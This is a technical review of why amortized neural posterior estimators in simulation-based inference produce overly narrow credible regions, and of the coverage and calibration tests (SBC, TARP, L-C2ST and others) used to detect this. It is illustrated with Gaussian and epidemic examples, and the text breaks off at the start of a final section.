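# Overconfidence and Coverage Failures in Amortized Neural Posterior Estimation

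## What an amortized posterior estimator does and what its credible regions claim

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) is a method for inferring the parameters of a scientific model that takes the form of a computer program. A researcher runs the program many times with different parameter values, trains a neural network on the results, and then gives the network a real observation. The network returns an approximate posterior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter values that could have produced the observation. The estimator is called amortized because, once trained, the same network can do this for any new observation in a single pass. Researchers use NPE in astronomy, neuroscience, economics and epidemiology. However, *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) found in a large set of tests that these distributions can be too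 narrow, so that a researcher who relies on them rules out parameter values that the data allow.

### A simulator whose likelihood is out of reach

Investigators of an influenza outbreak seldom know who infected whom, or when, but they often have a tally of how many households of each size had no cases, one case, two cases and so on. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (Kypraios, 2026) analyses such a tally from Seattle, where 56 of 259 people in 87 households caught influenza B in 1975–1976. The model has two unknown rates, one for infectious contacts with anyone in the population and one for those within a household. A simulator is a program that produces data x from parameters θ. Here, it takes values for the two rates, runs a random epidemic and records the final tally.

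Inference runs in the opposite direction, from the tally back to the rates. Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

Here p(θ) is the prior, which expresses what the researcher believes about the parameters before seeing the data. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of the data if the parameters were θ. The evidence p(x) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. The left-hand side is the posterior.

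The difficulty lies in the likelihood. Many different courses of an epidemic end in the same tally, and the likelihood has to add up the probabilities of all of them. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, write this as an integral over every possible execution of the program,

p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

where z stands for all the random events inside one run. The probability of one complete history is often easy to compute, but there are far too many histories to sum. If households were independent of one another, the likelihood would split into a product with one manageable factor per household. In the Seattle model a case in one household can infect people in any other, so the product does not hold, and Kypraios notes that exact evaluation is feasible only for very small populations.

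Statisticians had ways around this before neural networks, but they take a lot of computation. One is to sample the hidden history together with the parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through possible values that in the long run visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Mao and Deardon (2026), in *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models*, used MCMC on simulated epidemics among 500 individuals in which some infections went unreported. Each epidemic took about 108 minutes of computing, and for 35 epidemics out of 100 the walk failed their convergence checks. Another way is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps the draws whose output matches the observation exactly or closely. For a simpler model that records only the total number of cases, Kypraios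 needed ten million simulations to find 183 that ended with exactly 350 cases in a population of 1,500. Both methods have to be rerun for each new dataset. A network that Mao and Deardon trained for about 22 minutes on their partly reported epidemics then needed only roughly 0.3 seconds for each one.

In problems like these, nobody has the exact posterior to check the network's answer against, so it helps to start with a case simple enough to solve by hand. Let the parameter θ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and let the observation x equal θ plus independent N(0,1) noise. The exact posterior is then normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so its standard deviation is about 0.707. Suppose a trained network reports the correct mean x/2 for every observation, but a standard deviation of 0.5.

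### How training produces a posterior

An NPE network takes x as input and outputs a distribution q(θ | x). In the simplest version, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Kypraios uses a log-normal instead, because infection rates cannot be negative. When the posterior may have a more complicated shape, researchers usually use a normalizing flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into another through a series of invertible functions.

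Training needs a measure of how far q is from the exact posterior. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)] when θ comes from the exact posterior. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Since the network has to serve any observation, the quantity to minimize is this divergence averaged over the observations that the prior and simulator produce. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives

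average KL = E[log p(θ | x)] − E[log q(θ | x)]

where E is an average over pairs (θ, x). The exact posterior, which nobody can compute, appears only in the first term. That term does not depend on the network's weights, so training can ignore it. What remains is the NPE loss,

L = E[−log q(θ | x)]

or in words the expected negative log density that the network assigns to the true parameter.

The average KL is taken over pairs in which an observation x is drawn first and θ is then drawn from its exact posterior. Nobody can sample from that posterior, but drawing θ from the prior and then running the simulator to get x yields pairs with the same joint distribution. The researcher can therefore train the network to minimize the average of −log q over a set of simulated pairs.

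With unlimited simulations and a sufficiently flexible network, the exact posterior minimizes the loss. Real training has a fixed number of simulated pairs, called the simulation budget, and stops short of the minimum. The loss does not show how far short. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior has a loss of 1.072, and the estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 has a loss of 1.226. The difference, 0.153, is the average KL divergence. In a real problem, the researcher would see only the 1.226 and would not know that 1.072 was attainable.

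### Reading a posterior off a classifier

Neural ratio estimation (NRE) estimates the posterior by training a classifier. The training set contains equal numbers of two kinds of (θ, x) pairs. In pairs with label 1, the simulator produced x from θ, while in pairs with label 0, θ and x are independent. The classifier, a network d(θ, x), outputs the probability that a pair has label 1.

The two sorts of pairs have densities p(θ, x) and p(θ)p(x). Under the standard cross-entropy loss, a given pair (θ, x) contributes, up to a constant factor,

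−p(θ, x) log d − p(θ)p(x) log(1 − d)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives p(θ, x)/d = p(θ)p(x)/(1 − d). Write r for the ratio p(θ, x) / [p(θ)p(x)], which equals p(x | θ)/p(x), the ratio of likelihood to evidence. The best possible classifier is then

d = r / (1 + r)

and so r = d / (1 − d). By Bayes' rule the posterior is r times the prior, which means that a researcher can read an approximate posterior density directly from the classifier's output.

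In the Gaussian example with x = 1 and θ = −1, the best classifier outputs 0.197, which gives a ratio of 0.246. Multiplying this ratio by the prior density at θ = −1, 0.242, gives 0.059, the exact posterior density at that point.

The conversion also works in reverse, since dividing any approximate posterior by the prior gives a ratio and hence an implied classifier. If the posterior is too narrow, the classifier's outputs are too extreme. For the estimator that gives 0.5, the implied classifier outputs 0.035 instead of 0.197 at θ = −1, and 0.69 instead of 0.62 at θ = 0.5.

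In practice, NPE and NRE differ mainly in what happens after training. An NPE network produces posterior samples immediately. With NRE, the researcher still has to run MCMC or a similar procedure to get them, as Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulation-Based Inference*, although training the classifier is often easier and less computationally demanding.

### One network for every observation, or one fit for each

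Both objectives average over everything the prior and simulator can produce, which makes the resulting estimators amortized. This may be wasteful if only one observation matters. If x is 2 in the Gaussian example, simulations with θ near −2 contribute almost nothing to the posterior estimate.

Sequential methods save that effort. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes the general scheme. The first round draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator and trains a network. Each later round draws parameters from the current approximate posterior for the observation of interest, so that more of the simulations resemble that observation, and trains again. Because these parameters no longer come from the prior, the unmodified NPE loss would lead to the wrong posterior. Sequential versions of NPE have to correct for this, for instance by weighting the training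 pairs differently in the loss.

The result holds for only one observation, which makes it hard to check. A researcher can test an amortized estimator by simulating thousands of new observations with known parameters and passing them through the network. Testing a sequential method requires repeating the whole procedure, including the simulations, for every test observation. Hermans and colleagues did this for 300 observations at each simulation budget. On the problems common to both groups, evaluating a sequential or ABC method took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with about 200 for an amortized one. Even then, the test of a sequential method measures how well the procedure works in general and gives little information about the particular posterior that the researcher wants to publish. Delaunoy describes compromise methods that restrict the prior to a region around the observation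 of interest and train a network that is valid, and testable, within that region.

Hermans and colleagues recommend amortized methods for sensitive uses, mainly because these methods can be tested. The recommendation seems right, though amortization reduces accuracy because one network has to fit all observations at once. This loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap.

### Credible regions and their coverage

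Researchers usually summarize a posterior with a credible region, a set of parameter values that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 95%. This share is the nominal level. Many regions contain 95% of the probability, and researchers usually choose the smallest, which consists of the values with the highest posterior density. For a normal posterior, this region runs from 1.96 standard deviations below the mean to 1.96 above it.

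A 95% region from an approximate posterior holds 95% of the approximate probability, which by itself guarantees nothing about the true parameter. For the Seattle influenza B outbreak, Kypraios estimates the chance of escaping infection from one infectious member of the household. The 95% interval from NPE is 0.761 to 0.931, while an earlier ABC analysis gave 0.725 to 0.969, which is more than 40% wider. The NPE interval may be better, because ABC accepts near-matches that inflate its uncertainty, or it may be too narrow, because the log-normal approximation introduces an error of its own. Kypraios raises both possibilities and warns against reading much into small differences in width. Since the true rates are unknown, this one dataset can't show which explanation is right.

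What can settle it, at least on average, is to count how often the regions succeed when the truth is known. Hermans and colleagues define the expected coverage of an estimator as the probability that its credible region contains the true parameter, when the parameter comes from the prior and the data from the simulator:

expected coverage = E[1 if θ lies in the region for x, 0 otherwise]

An estimator is conservative at a given nominal level if its expected coverage is at least that level, and overconfident if its expected coverage is lower. The exact posterior counts as conservative because its expected coverage equals the nominal level.

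In the Gaussian example, the estimator's 95% interval is x/2 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or x/2 ± 0.98. The true parameter varies around x/2 with a standard deviation of 0.707, so the interval extends only 0.98/0.707 = 1.39 true standard deviations to either side. A normal variable falls within that distance about 83% of the time, so the interval misses the parameter in about one case in six instead of the expected one in twenty.

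Some trained networks produce intervals whose coverage is close to the nominal level. Mao and Deardon's 95% intervals covered the true parameters between 94.8% and 97.3% of the time on 1,000 held-out simulated epidemics for each of three kinds of data.

Expected coverage is an average over observations, so it can be good even when coverage is bad for the observation of interest. Local coverage is the probability that the region contains the true parameter given one particular observation. It generally varies with the observation, but in the Gaussian example it is 83% for every x because the error in the standard deviation is the same everywhere.

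### Why a region that is too wide does less harm

If approximations are never exact, the direction of their error matters, but many measures of accuracy don't reflect it. Hermans and colleagues give an example with two approximate posteriors, one too narrow and one too wide. A classifier trained to tell samples of the approximation from samples of the exact posterior scores 0.7 on both, where 0.5 means indistinguishable and 1 means no overlap, so the two are equally accurate by this measure.

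For a scientist, a credible region that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. Hermans and colleagues base this argument on Karl Popper's view that science advances by refuting hypotheses, since it can never finally verify them. Researchers use a credible region to refute parameter values, because they stop considering those outside it. A region that is too wide keeps some implausible values, which later data can still rule out. But if the region is too narrow, the researcher may discard the true value, and later work then builds on a mistake that nobody has reason to revisit. Hermans and colleagues conclude that posterior estimators should be conservative at any simulation budget, even if they do not closely match the exact posterior.

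In the Gaussian example, the error becomes large in the tails, where values are excluded. The exact posterior puts 2.3% of its probability on values more than 1.41 above the mean. The estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5, which is only 29% too small, puts 0.23% there, about a tenth as much.

The argument is persuasive for research that will go on collecting data. It is weaker when somebody has to act on the posterior now. A health agency that must choose between two measures is also harmed by a region too wide to favor either. In Delaunoy's more general form of the argument, each kind of error has a loss, and the best decision depends on both losses and the posterior probabilities. The preference for conservative errors then follows from a judgment that wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis does much more harm than failing to reject a false one. That judgment will hold in most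 scientific settings but has to be made case by case.

Correct coverage also does not show that an estimator has learned anything from the data. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior is perfectly calibrated in expectation. Its 95% region contains the true parameter exactly 95% of the time, because the true parameter is drawn from the prior. The table compares this estimator with three others for the Gaussian example.

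| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval extends | Expected coverage | NPE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | x/2 | 0.707 | ±1.39 | 95% | 1.072 |
| Too narrow | x/2 | 0.5 | ±0.98 | 83% | 1.226 |
| Too wide | x/2 | 1 | ±1.96 | 99.4% | 1.169 |
| Prior | 0 | 1 | ±1.96 | 95% | 1.419 |

The prior matches the exact posterior on overall coverage but has the worst loss of the four, behind even the overconfident estimator. Its local coverage is also uneven. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 99.4% of the exact posterior when x is 0, but only 74% when x is 3. Hermans and colleagues therefore advise reporting coverage together with a measure of information, such as the average gain in log density over the prior. That gain is zero for the prior, 0.19 for the estimator that is too narrow, 0.25 for the one that is too wide, and 0.35 for the exact posterior.

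## Testing whether credible regions hold the true parameter as often as they claim

A researcher can estimate expected coverage by simulating more pairs of parameters and data, then calculating the fraction of pairs for which the credible region contains the true parameter. This does not require the exact posterior, because each simulation starts from a known true parameter.

### Counting hits on fresh simulations

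The test uses n pairs (θ, x) that were not used in training. For each x, the network gives an approximate posterior q(θ | x), whose smallest 95% region consists of all parameter values with a density at or above some threshold. The true θ counts as a hit if its density meets that threshold and as a miss otherwise. The share of hits estimates the expected coverage at the 95% level.

There are two common ways to find the threshold. Hermans and colleagues computed q on a grid of parameter values and used bisection to find the density above which 95% of the probability lies. With 100 grid points per parameter, this takes a million evaluations for three parameters and ten billion for five, so it suits only problems with few parameters. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) describes the other way, which is to draw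 samples from q(θ | x), compute the density at each, and take the value that 5% of these densities fall below. A normalizing flow provides both samples and densities, so this works for NPE with many parameters.

Suppose one test pair in the Gaussian example has x = 1 and θ = 1.6. The estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a normal posterior centered on 0.5, and its 95% region contains the values whose density is at least 0.117. The density at 1.6 is 0.071, so the pair counts as a miss. The exact posterior's 95% interval extends to 1.89, so it contains θ.

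The same pairs can be used to test every other nominal level. Researchers usually plot expected coverage against nominal level, so that correct coverage lies on the diagonal and an overconfident estimator's curve lies below it. The curve for the estimator that reports 0.5 passes through 37% at the 50% level and 83% at the 95% level.

Each pair is either a hit or a miss, so the estimated coverage c has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). At 95% coverage, this is about 1.3 percentage points with 300 pairs and 0.3 points with 5,000. Some applications use far fewer pairs. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026), which infers the properties of metals from small mechanical tests, has 90 held-out cases, giving a standard error of 2.3 points. With 90 cases, if an estimator's 95% regions hold the parameter only 90% of the time, its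 estimated coverage would still fall within two standard errors of 95% more than 40% of the time. The points on one plot also share test pairs, so chance can push a whole stretch of the curve to one side of the diagonal.

Because an amortized network needs no retraining, Hermans and colleagues could test theirs on up to 100,000 pairs per problem, which took between a few hours and a few days. Sequential methods start over for every test observation, which can make testing them impractically slow. The slowest simulator in the study, which follows a stream of stars disturbed by clumps of dark matter, takes about 39 seconds per run. At that speed, one processor core produces 5,000 test pairs in 55 hours. Testing a sequential method on 300 observations would take the same core 140 days with 1,024 simulations per observation, and 49 years with 131,072, the largest number used in the study. Hermans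 and colleagues did not attempt this test. It would also be less precise, because it would use 300 observations instead of thousands.

### Ranks instead of regions

Many researchers use a related test called simulation-based calibration (SBC), which Sean Talts and colleagues proposed in 2018. For each test pair, the researcher draws, say, 99 samples from q(θ | x) and counts how many are smaller than the true θ, which gives its rank. If q is the exact posterior, the true θ is just another draw from the same distribution, so each rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely and a histogram of the ranks over all test pairs should be flat.

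The shape of the histogram shows how the posteriors are wrong. If they are too narrow, the true parameter too often lies above or below nearly all the samples, and the ranks pile up at both ends. For the estimator that reports 0.5, 18% of the ranks fall in the lowest tenth and another 18% in the highest. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a consistent bias produces a slope. The coverage plot does not show the direction of a bias, so it is worth including both plots.

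The rank test gives one histogram per parameter, so it can miss errors in how the parameters depend on one another. *L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) reports such a case for a four-parameter model of brain signals. The rank test found nothing wrong with any single parameter, but the coverage curve for all four together departed from the diagonal.

The ranking can use any number S(θ, x) that depends on the parameter and the data, not just the parameter itself, because for an exact posterior the true θ and the samples remain interchangeable. One choice is the estimator's density, S = q(θ | x). The true parameter lies in the 95% region when at least 5% of the samples have a lower density, meaning that its rank is not among the lowest 5%. A flat histogram for this S therefore means correct expected coverage at every level. Laplante and colleagues note that this makes the coverage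 test a special case of SBC.

The errors the test can find also depend on the choice of S. An estimator that always returns the prior passes the coverage test and also gives a flat histogram for each parameter. Modrák and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that SBC can detect this failure if S depends on the data, and they recommend using the likelihood p(x | θ). In the Gaussian example, the true parameter has a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the exact posterior.

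Simulation-based inference is used for models with intractable likelihoods, so its users need another quantity that depends on both θ and x. The estimator's own density isn't a suitable substitute, because it won't depend on x if the estimator has failed to use the data.

### Regions around random points

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test called Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP). For each test pair (θ, x), the researcher picks a reference point r in the parameter space, draws samples from the estimated posterior q(θ | x), and records the fraction that lie closer to r than the true θ does. If q is exact, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. TARP amounts to simulation-based calibration (SBC) that ranks distances from r. It needs only samples, so it also works for generative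 models that don't provide a density.

Lemos and colleagues tried TARP on Gaussian posteriors with up to 1,000 parameters, and the correct posterior stayed on the diagonal. They then constructed a bias that varied with the true parameter so that the ordinary coverage test could not detect it, and TARP detected it. In a second experiment, they reconstructed a 256-parameter image of a distant galaxy from light bent by another galaxy. With 500 simulations, TARP accepted an exact sampler and rejected a slightly biased one. They could not run the ordinary coverage test on this problem.

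By the method's theorem, q equals the exact posterior if expected coverage is correct at every level for every rule r(x) that places the reference point according to the data. The theorem also requires that both densities be continuous and that q leave out no region that the exact posterior includes. Because r(x) can be any such rule, the regions can differ from one observation to another. Errors at different observations can cancel under one rule, but they cannot cancel under every rule.

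A real test uses only one or a few rules for choosing reference points, so the guarantee does not apply to it. If the reference points are drawn independently of the data, the prior also passes TARP. Lemos and colleagues showed this with a normal model of 50 data points. The prior failed clearly when they instead placed the reference point at a random distance from the first data point.

In the Gaussian example, if r is the posterior mean x/2, the regions are intervals around the mean, and TARP becomes the ordinary coverage test. If r is x, ranking by distance is the same as ranking by likelihood, because the likelihood falls as θ moves away from x. The prior then fails by the same margin as before, 70% against 50%, without anyone having to compute a likelihood. For a time series or an image, r could be any rough estimate of the parameters calculated from the data. Users of TARP should choose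 r this way by default, because with the usual random points the test cannot detect an estimator that only returns the prior.

### Reporting what the estimator has learned

The same test pairs also give the information gain, which should be reported with coverage and equals the average of log q(θ | x) over the pairs minus the average log prior density. The first term alone, the held-out log density, ranks estimators in the same order but has no natural zero. Like the training loss, neither measure has a known target value, so both help in choosing between estimators, while coverage helps in deciding whether to trust the one chosen.

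### How an average hides local failure

In the Gaussian example, an estimator could always report the correct mean, but a standard deviation of 0.61 when x is positive and 0.93 otherwise. When x is positive, its 95% interval extends 1.20 to either side of the mean, or 1.69 standard deviations of the exact posterior, and contains the true parameter 91% of the time. Otherwise, the interval extends 1.82, or 2.58 exact standard deviations, and contains the parameter 99% of the time. Each case makes up half of all observations, so expected coverage is 95%. The estimator would therefore get a perfect test result even though its intervals for positive observations miss the true parameter almost twice as often as they should.

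Checking other nominal levels helps a little. At the 50% level, the same estimator's coverage is 44% for positive observations and 62% for the rest, which average to 53%. A test with 5,000 pairs would detect this departure from 50%, but the estimator would look slightly conservative even though it is overconfident for half of its inputs. With 300 pairs, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the departure would not stand out.

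*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that passing a calibration test is necessary but not sufficient for a posterior to be correct, even with a single parameter.

Local coverage can be measured directly on benchmark problems where exact posterior samples are available. *CP4SBI* (2025) draws 1,000 of these samples for a fixed observation, calculates the share that falls inside the estimator's region, and averages the absolute difference between that share and the nominal level over up to 500 observations. For the estimator that gives 0.61 or 0.93, the average difference is four percentage points, even though its expected coverage is correct.

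Laplante and colleagues use the same idea to define a measure of error that the prior does not pass. Let c(x) be the local coverage of the region for x. Whether that region contains θ is a yes-or-no event, with probability c(x) under the exact posterior and 0.95 under the estimator. KL-based miscoverage is the KL divergence between these two probabilities, averaged over observations:

average of c(x) log[c(x)/0.95] + (1 − c(x)) log[(1 − c(x))/0.05]

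The KL-based measure compares c(x) with 95% at each observation and then averages, whereas the ordinary measure averages c(x) first. Because the divergence is never negative, excess coverage at one observation cannot offset a shortfall at another. The KL-based measure is zero only if local coverage is right for almost every observation. The prior cannot achieve this unless the data carry almost no information about whether the parameter lies in the prior's credible region.

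| Estimator in the Gaussian example | Expected coverage | Average distance of local coverage from 95% | KL-based miscoverage | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 95% | 0 points | 0 | 0.35 |
| Reports 0.61 or 0.93 | 95% | 4 points | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| Prior | 95% | 5 points | 0.043 | 0 |
| Too wide (reports 1) | 99.4% | 4 points | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Too narrow (reports 0.5) | 83% | 12 points | 0.090 | 0.19 |

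The measure penalizes regions that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow, so a high value alone does not show overconfidence. However, the penalty for excess width at the 95% level is at most 0.051, the score of a region that always contains the parameter, while a region that never contains it scores 3.0.

KL-based miscalibration extends the idea from one region to the whole distribution of ranks. For a chosen S, it is the KL divergence of the distribution of ranks at each x from uniform, averaged over x. If S is the density q(θ | x), the miscalibration is at least as large as the miscoverage at any level, because it takes all levels into account.

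Both measures depend on c(x) at each separate x, but we can't calculate c(x) from a typical simulated test set, which has only one true parameter per observation. Laplante and colleagues prove that neither measure can exceed the average KL divergence between the exact posterior and q. For the estimator that reports 0.5, the miscoverage is 0.090, below its divergence of 0.153. That divergence is the NPE loss minus a constant, so an estimator with a lower held-out loss also has a smaller upper bound on its miscoverage. Most users therefore don't need to compute anything new, but they have another reason to report held-out log density.

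### Testing the posterior for one observation

Deistler and colleagues divide coverage checks into global ones, which average over observations, and local ones, which concern a single observation. Someone about to publish one posterior needs a local check. Each simulated observation comes with only one true parameter, so a local check has to use information from similar observations, usually by training a second model.

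David Zhao and colleagues proposed the local coverage test in 2021. It uses the same record of hits and misses as the ordinary test, but instead of averaging them, the researcher trains a model to predict from x the probability that the region contains the true parameter. The prediction at the observation of interest, x₀, estimates local coverage. For the estimator that reports 0.61 or 0.93, a good model would predict 91% for positive x and 99% otherwise. The researcher repeats this for many nominal levels and combines the differences between predicted coverage and nominal level into one statistic. To learn how large the statistic becomes by chance, the researcher retrains the model many times on artificial ranks drawn from a uniform distribution, which the real ranks would follow if the estimator were exact.

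L-C2ST, the local classifier two-sample test of Linhart and colleagues, compares the posteriors themselves instead of their regions. Its starting point is the classifier that tries to tell samples of the exact posterior from samples of the approximation. Normally this classifier needs exact posterior samples at x₀, which nobody has. Linhart and colleagues avoid the problem by training one classifier for all observations:

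1. For each held-out pair (θ, x), draw one further parameter from q(θ | x). Give the original pair label 1 and the pair with the new parameter label 0.
2. Train a classifier d(θ, x) to predict the label. The best possible classifier outputs p(θ | x) / [p(θ | x) + q(θ | x)], which is one half wherever the two posteriors agree.
3. Draw samples from q(θ | x₀) and average the squared difference between d and one half.
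4. Shuffle the labels, retrain and recompute the average, many times over. If the original value exceeds 95% of those from shuffled labels, reject the posterior at x₀.

This classifier is built like the one in NRE, except that the pairs with label 0 come from the estimator instead of the prior. Its output also shows where the estimator goes wrong. For the estimator with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best classifier outputs 0.41 at the posterior mean, where the estimator puts too much probability, and 0.66 at a distance of 1 from the mean, where the estimator puts too little.

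The test has a faster version when q is a normalizing flow. The flow turns normal noise into posterior samples, so running it backward on the true parameters should give normal noise again. The classifier compares the result with fresh noise. The classifiers that represent pure chance no longer depend on q, so the researcher can train them once and use them for any number of estimators.

Linhart and colleagues tested both methods on two benchmark problems, using ten observations and an estimator trained on only 1,000 simulations for each. On the first, which has two parameters, the flow version of L-C2ST needed 2,000 held-out pairs to detect the error every time. The local coverage test needed 5,000, as did a classifier with access to exact posterior samples. On the second, which has five parameters and eight-dimensional data, L-C2ST again reached full detection, but the local coverage test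 never did. All the tests kept the false alarm rate at the intended 5%. Linhart and colleagues invented L-C2ST and ran the local coverage test with default settings, so the local coverage test may do better with more careful tuning.

They then returned to the model of brain signals, which has 1,024 data points per observation. The global coverage test had detected a problem with this model without locating it. One of the model's parameters, the gain, ranges from −20 to 20. According to L-C2ST, the posterior was worst near both ends of this range and better toward the middle. For an observation simulated with a gain of 10, L-C2ST rejected the posterior, and the classifier's output indicated that the distribution of each pair of parameters was too wide.

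A local test can miss errors if its classifier is weak, because a weak classifier outputs values near one half everywhere, just as a strong one does when the posterior is correct. Retraining on shuffled labels protects against false alarms but not against these missed errors. This problem seems to have occurred in the five-parameter example. As the estimator's training set grew, the L-C2ST statistic fell much faster than that of the classifier with access to the exact posterior, so L-C2ST made the estimators look better than they were. Linhart and colleagues attribute this to the higher dimension of the data and advise checking the classifier by cross-validation. A rejection is therefore good evidence against a posterior, but a pass means little until the researcher has shown that the classifier can detect errors of a relevant size, for instance by deliberately narrowing the posterior and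 repeating the test.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, condition the check on the observed data without a second model. They draw parameters from the approximate posterior for the real observation, simulate a new dataset from each, and use the estimator to compute a posterior given the real and new data together. If all the posteriors are exact, the parameter that produced the new data is a random draw from this combined posterior, so its rank should again be uniform. The procedure takes a few seconds with an amortized network.

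Säilynoja and colleagues tested calibration conditional on observed data, using networks for two models of human decision-making that combine reaction times with brain recordings. Both networks passed ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC). When the test was conditioned on each of two real datasets, the first model's network showed a minor problem on one of them. The second model's network was badly miscalibrated on both for one parameter, the average time a person takes to encode what they see. Ordinary SBC can also give a false warning. In a model of hares and lynxes fitted by MCMC, it indicated a problem caused by implausible parameter values, which disappeared once the researchers conditioned on the historical record of pelts.

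Posterior SBC has its own weakness because it draws its test parameters from the posterior under test. If the Gaussian estimator that reports 0.5 instead of 0.707 is too narrow by the same factor when it receives two observations, its test parameters are too close together, and the combined posterior covers them 91% of the time. True coverage is 83%. The test detects the overconfidence but greatly understates it, and Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. The estimator must also accept the observed and simulated data as one larger dataset. That is easy when the data are repeated trials, as in the decision models. For a single epidemic, the researcher would have to train a network on pairs of epidemics that share the same rates.

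### Estimators that pass and still disagree

Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, show how much the standard tests can miss. They estimated a single cosmological parameter, f_NL, which describes how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a normal distribution. They trained NRE networks on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300, and the networks passed both SBC and TARP on 200 further simulations. Alokda and colleagues then applied the networks to 1,000 simulations in which f_NL was always zero, and compared the results with posteriors from a conventional analysis that assumes a normal likelihood.

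The network and the conventional analysis agreed closely on the posterior means but not on the widths. When the data were the power spectrum, which records how strongly matter clusters at each scale, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97 for the mean but 0.48 for the standard deviation. The network's 68% intervals contained the true value in 58% of the simulations, compared with 71% for the conventional analysis. At the 95% level, the figures were 93% and 97%. The network was too confident about the center of the posterior, but its tails were nearly right.

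The opposite error appeared when Alokda and colleagues added the bispectrum, which measures three-point clustering. More data should usually narrow a posterior. In the conventional analysis, the standard deviation from the combined data was no larger than the smaller of the two from the separate sources in 84% of simulations. The neural networks had all passed the coverage tests, but this happened in 7% of simulations for those chosen by their SBC results and 20% for those chosen by their loss.

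Even an exact posterior need not match the nominal coverage level at a fixed parameter value. In the Gaussian example, the exact 95% interval contains the parameter 99.4% of the time if θ is 0 and 78% of the time if θ is 2. Alokda and colleagues therefore use coverage at a fixed value only to compare methods. Their reference, the conventional analysis, is not exact either. Of the study's five data sets, only the power spectrum passed all six normality tests, so the comparison is most trustworthy there. The 68% intervals fell short for the power spectrum too, so a faulty reference is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

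The passes are weaker evidence than they seem. With 200 simulations, the standard error of the measured coverage at the 68% level is 3.3 percentage points. Alokda and colleagues also used the rank test to choose the training settings for their main networks from 300 trials, so a good result on that test is less informative. Still, networks selected by loss also passed, and the tests would probably have revealed a ten-point shortfall across the whole range of f_NL. More likely, excess coverage at other values of f_NL offset the shortfall at zero.

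As a final check, they compared their method on the power spectrum with NPE and with a version of NRE designed to be more conservative. All three passed SBC and TARP, but their standard deviations for the same simulation typically differed by up to 10–25%, and NPE's posteriors were somewhat narrower than those from their method. For comparison, the estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.61 instead of 0.707 is 14% too narrow, which lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 91%.

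## When credible regions come out too narrow, and why

The best-known evidence of overconfidence in simulation-based inference is the benchmark by Hermans and colleagues, who tested seven methods on seven simulators and found every method overconfident on at least one. Later tests have found the same failure in newer networks, although not on every problem.

### Seven methods on seven simulators

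Two of the methods, NPE and NRE, are amortized. The other five start over for each observation: sequential versions of NPE and NRE, a sequential method that learns the likelihood and then runs MCMC, and two forms of ABC. The simulators ranged from a toy problem to models that astronomers use.

| Simulator | What the methods infer | Time for 1,000 runs on one core |
|---|---|---|
| SLCP ("simple likelihood, complex posterior") | 2 of the 5 parameters behind four random points | 0.2 seconds |
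| Weinberg | Fermi's constant, from particle collisions | 0.2 seconds |
| M/G/1 | 3 parameters of a queue | 0.2 seconds |
| Spatial SIR | Infection and recovery rates of an epidemic on a grid | 9 seconds |
| Lotka–Volterra | The predator's parameters in a predator–prey model | 19 seconds |
| Gravitational waves | Masses of two colliding black holes | 9 minutes |
| Stellar streams | Dark matter mass | 11 hours |

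Hermans and colleagues used budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each amortized method, simulator and budget, they trained five networks, each for 100 passes through the training set. They measured expected coverage at nominal levels from 5% to 95%, using at least 5,000 fresh pairs for the amortized methods and 300 observations for the others.

Overconfidence was generally worst for the non-amortized methods with small simulation budgets. This is a problem for the sequential methods, because the reason to use them is to save simulations. A larger budget usually helped, but some estimators remained overconfident even at large budgets. The posterior density at the true parameter usually rose with the budget, so an estimator could become more accurate and still have credible regions that were too narrow.

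The failures of ABC show that neural networks are not the only source of the problem. Hermans and colleagues used a simple version that keeps the 1% of draws whose output is closest to the observation, or the closest 100 if that is more. With 1,024 simulations, it keeps almost a tenth of the draws from the prior. Such loose matching can make the posterior too wide, but it can also move probability to the wrong place. Estimating a density from the few accepted draws adds further error.

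No problem in the benchmark had more than three inferred parameters. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results in higher dimensions, but they did not test this. They also left the non-amortized methods out of the two astronomy problems and ran the sequential likelihood method on only three of the seven simulators. All the observations came from the simulator itself, so the benchmark does not measure the error that arises when real data differ from simulations.

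### What newer tests have found

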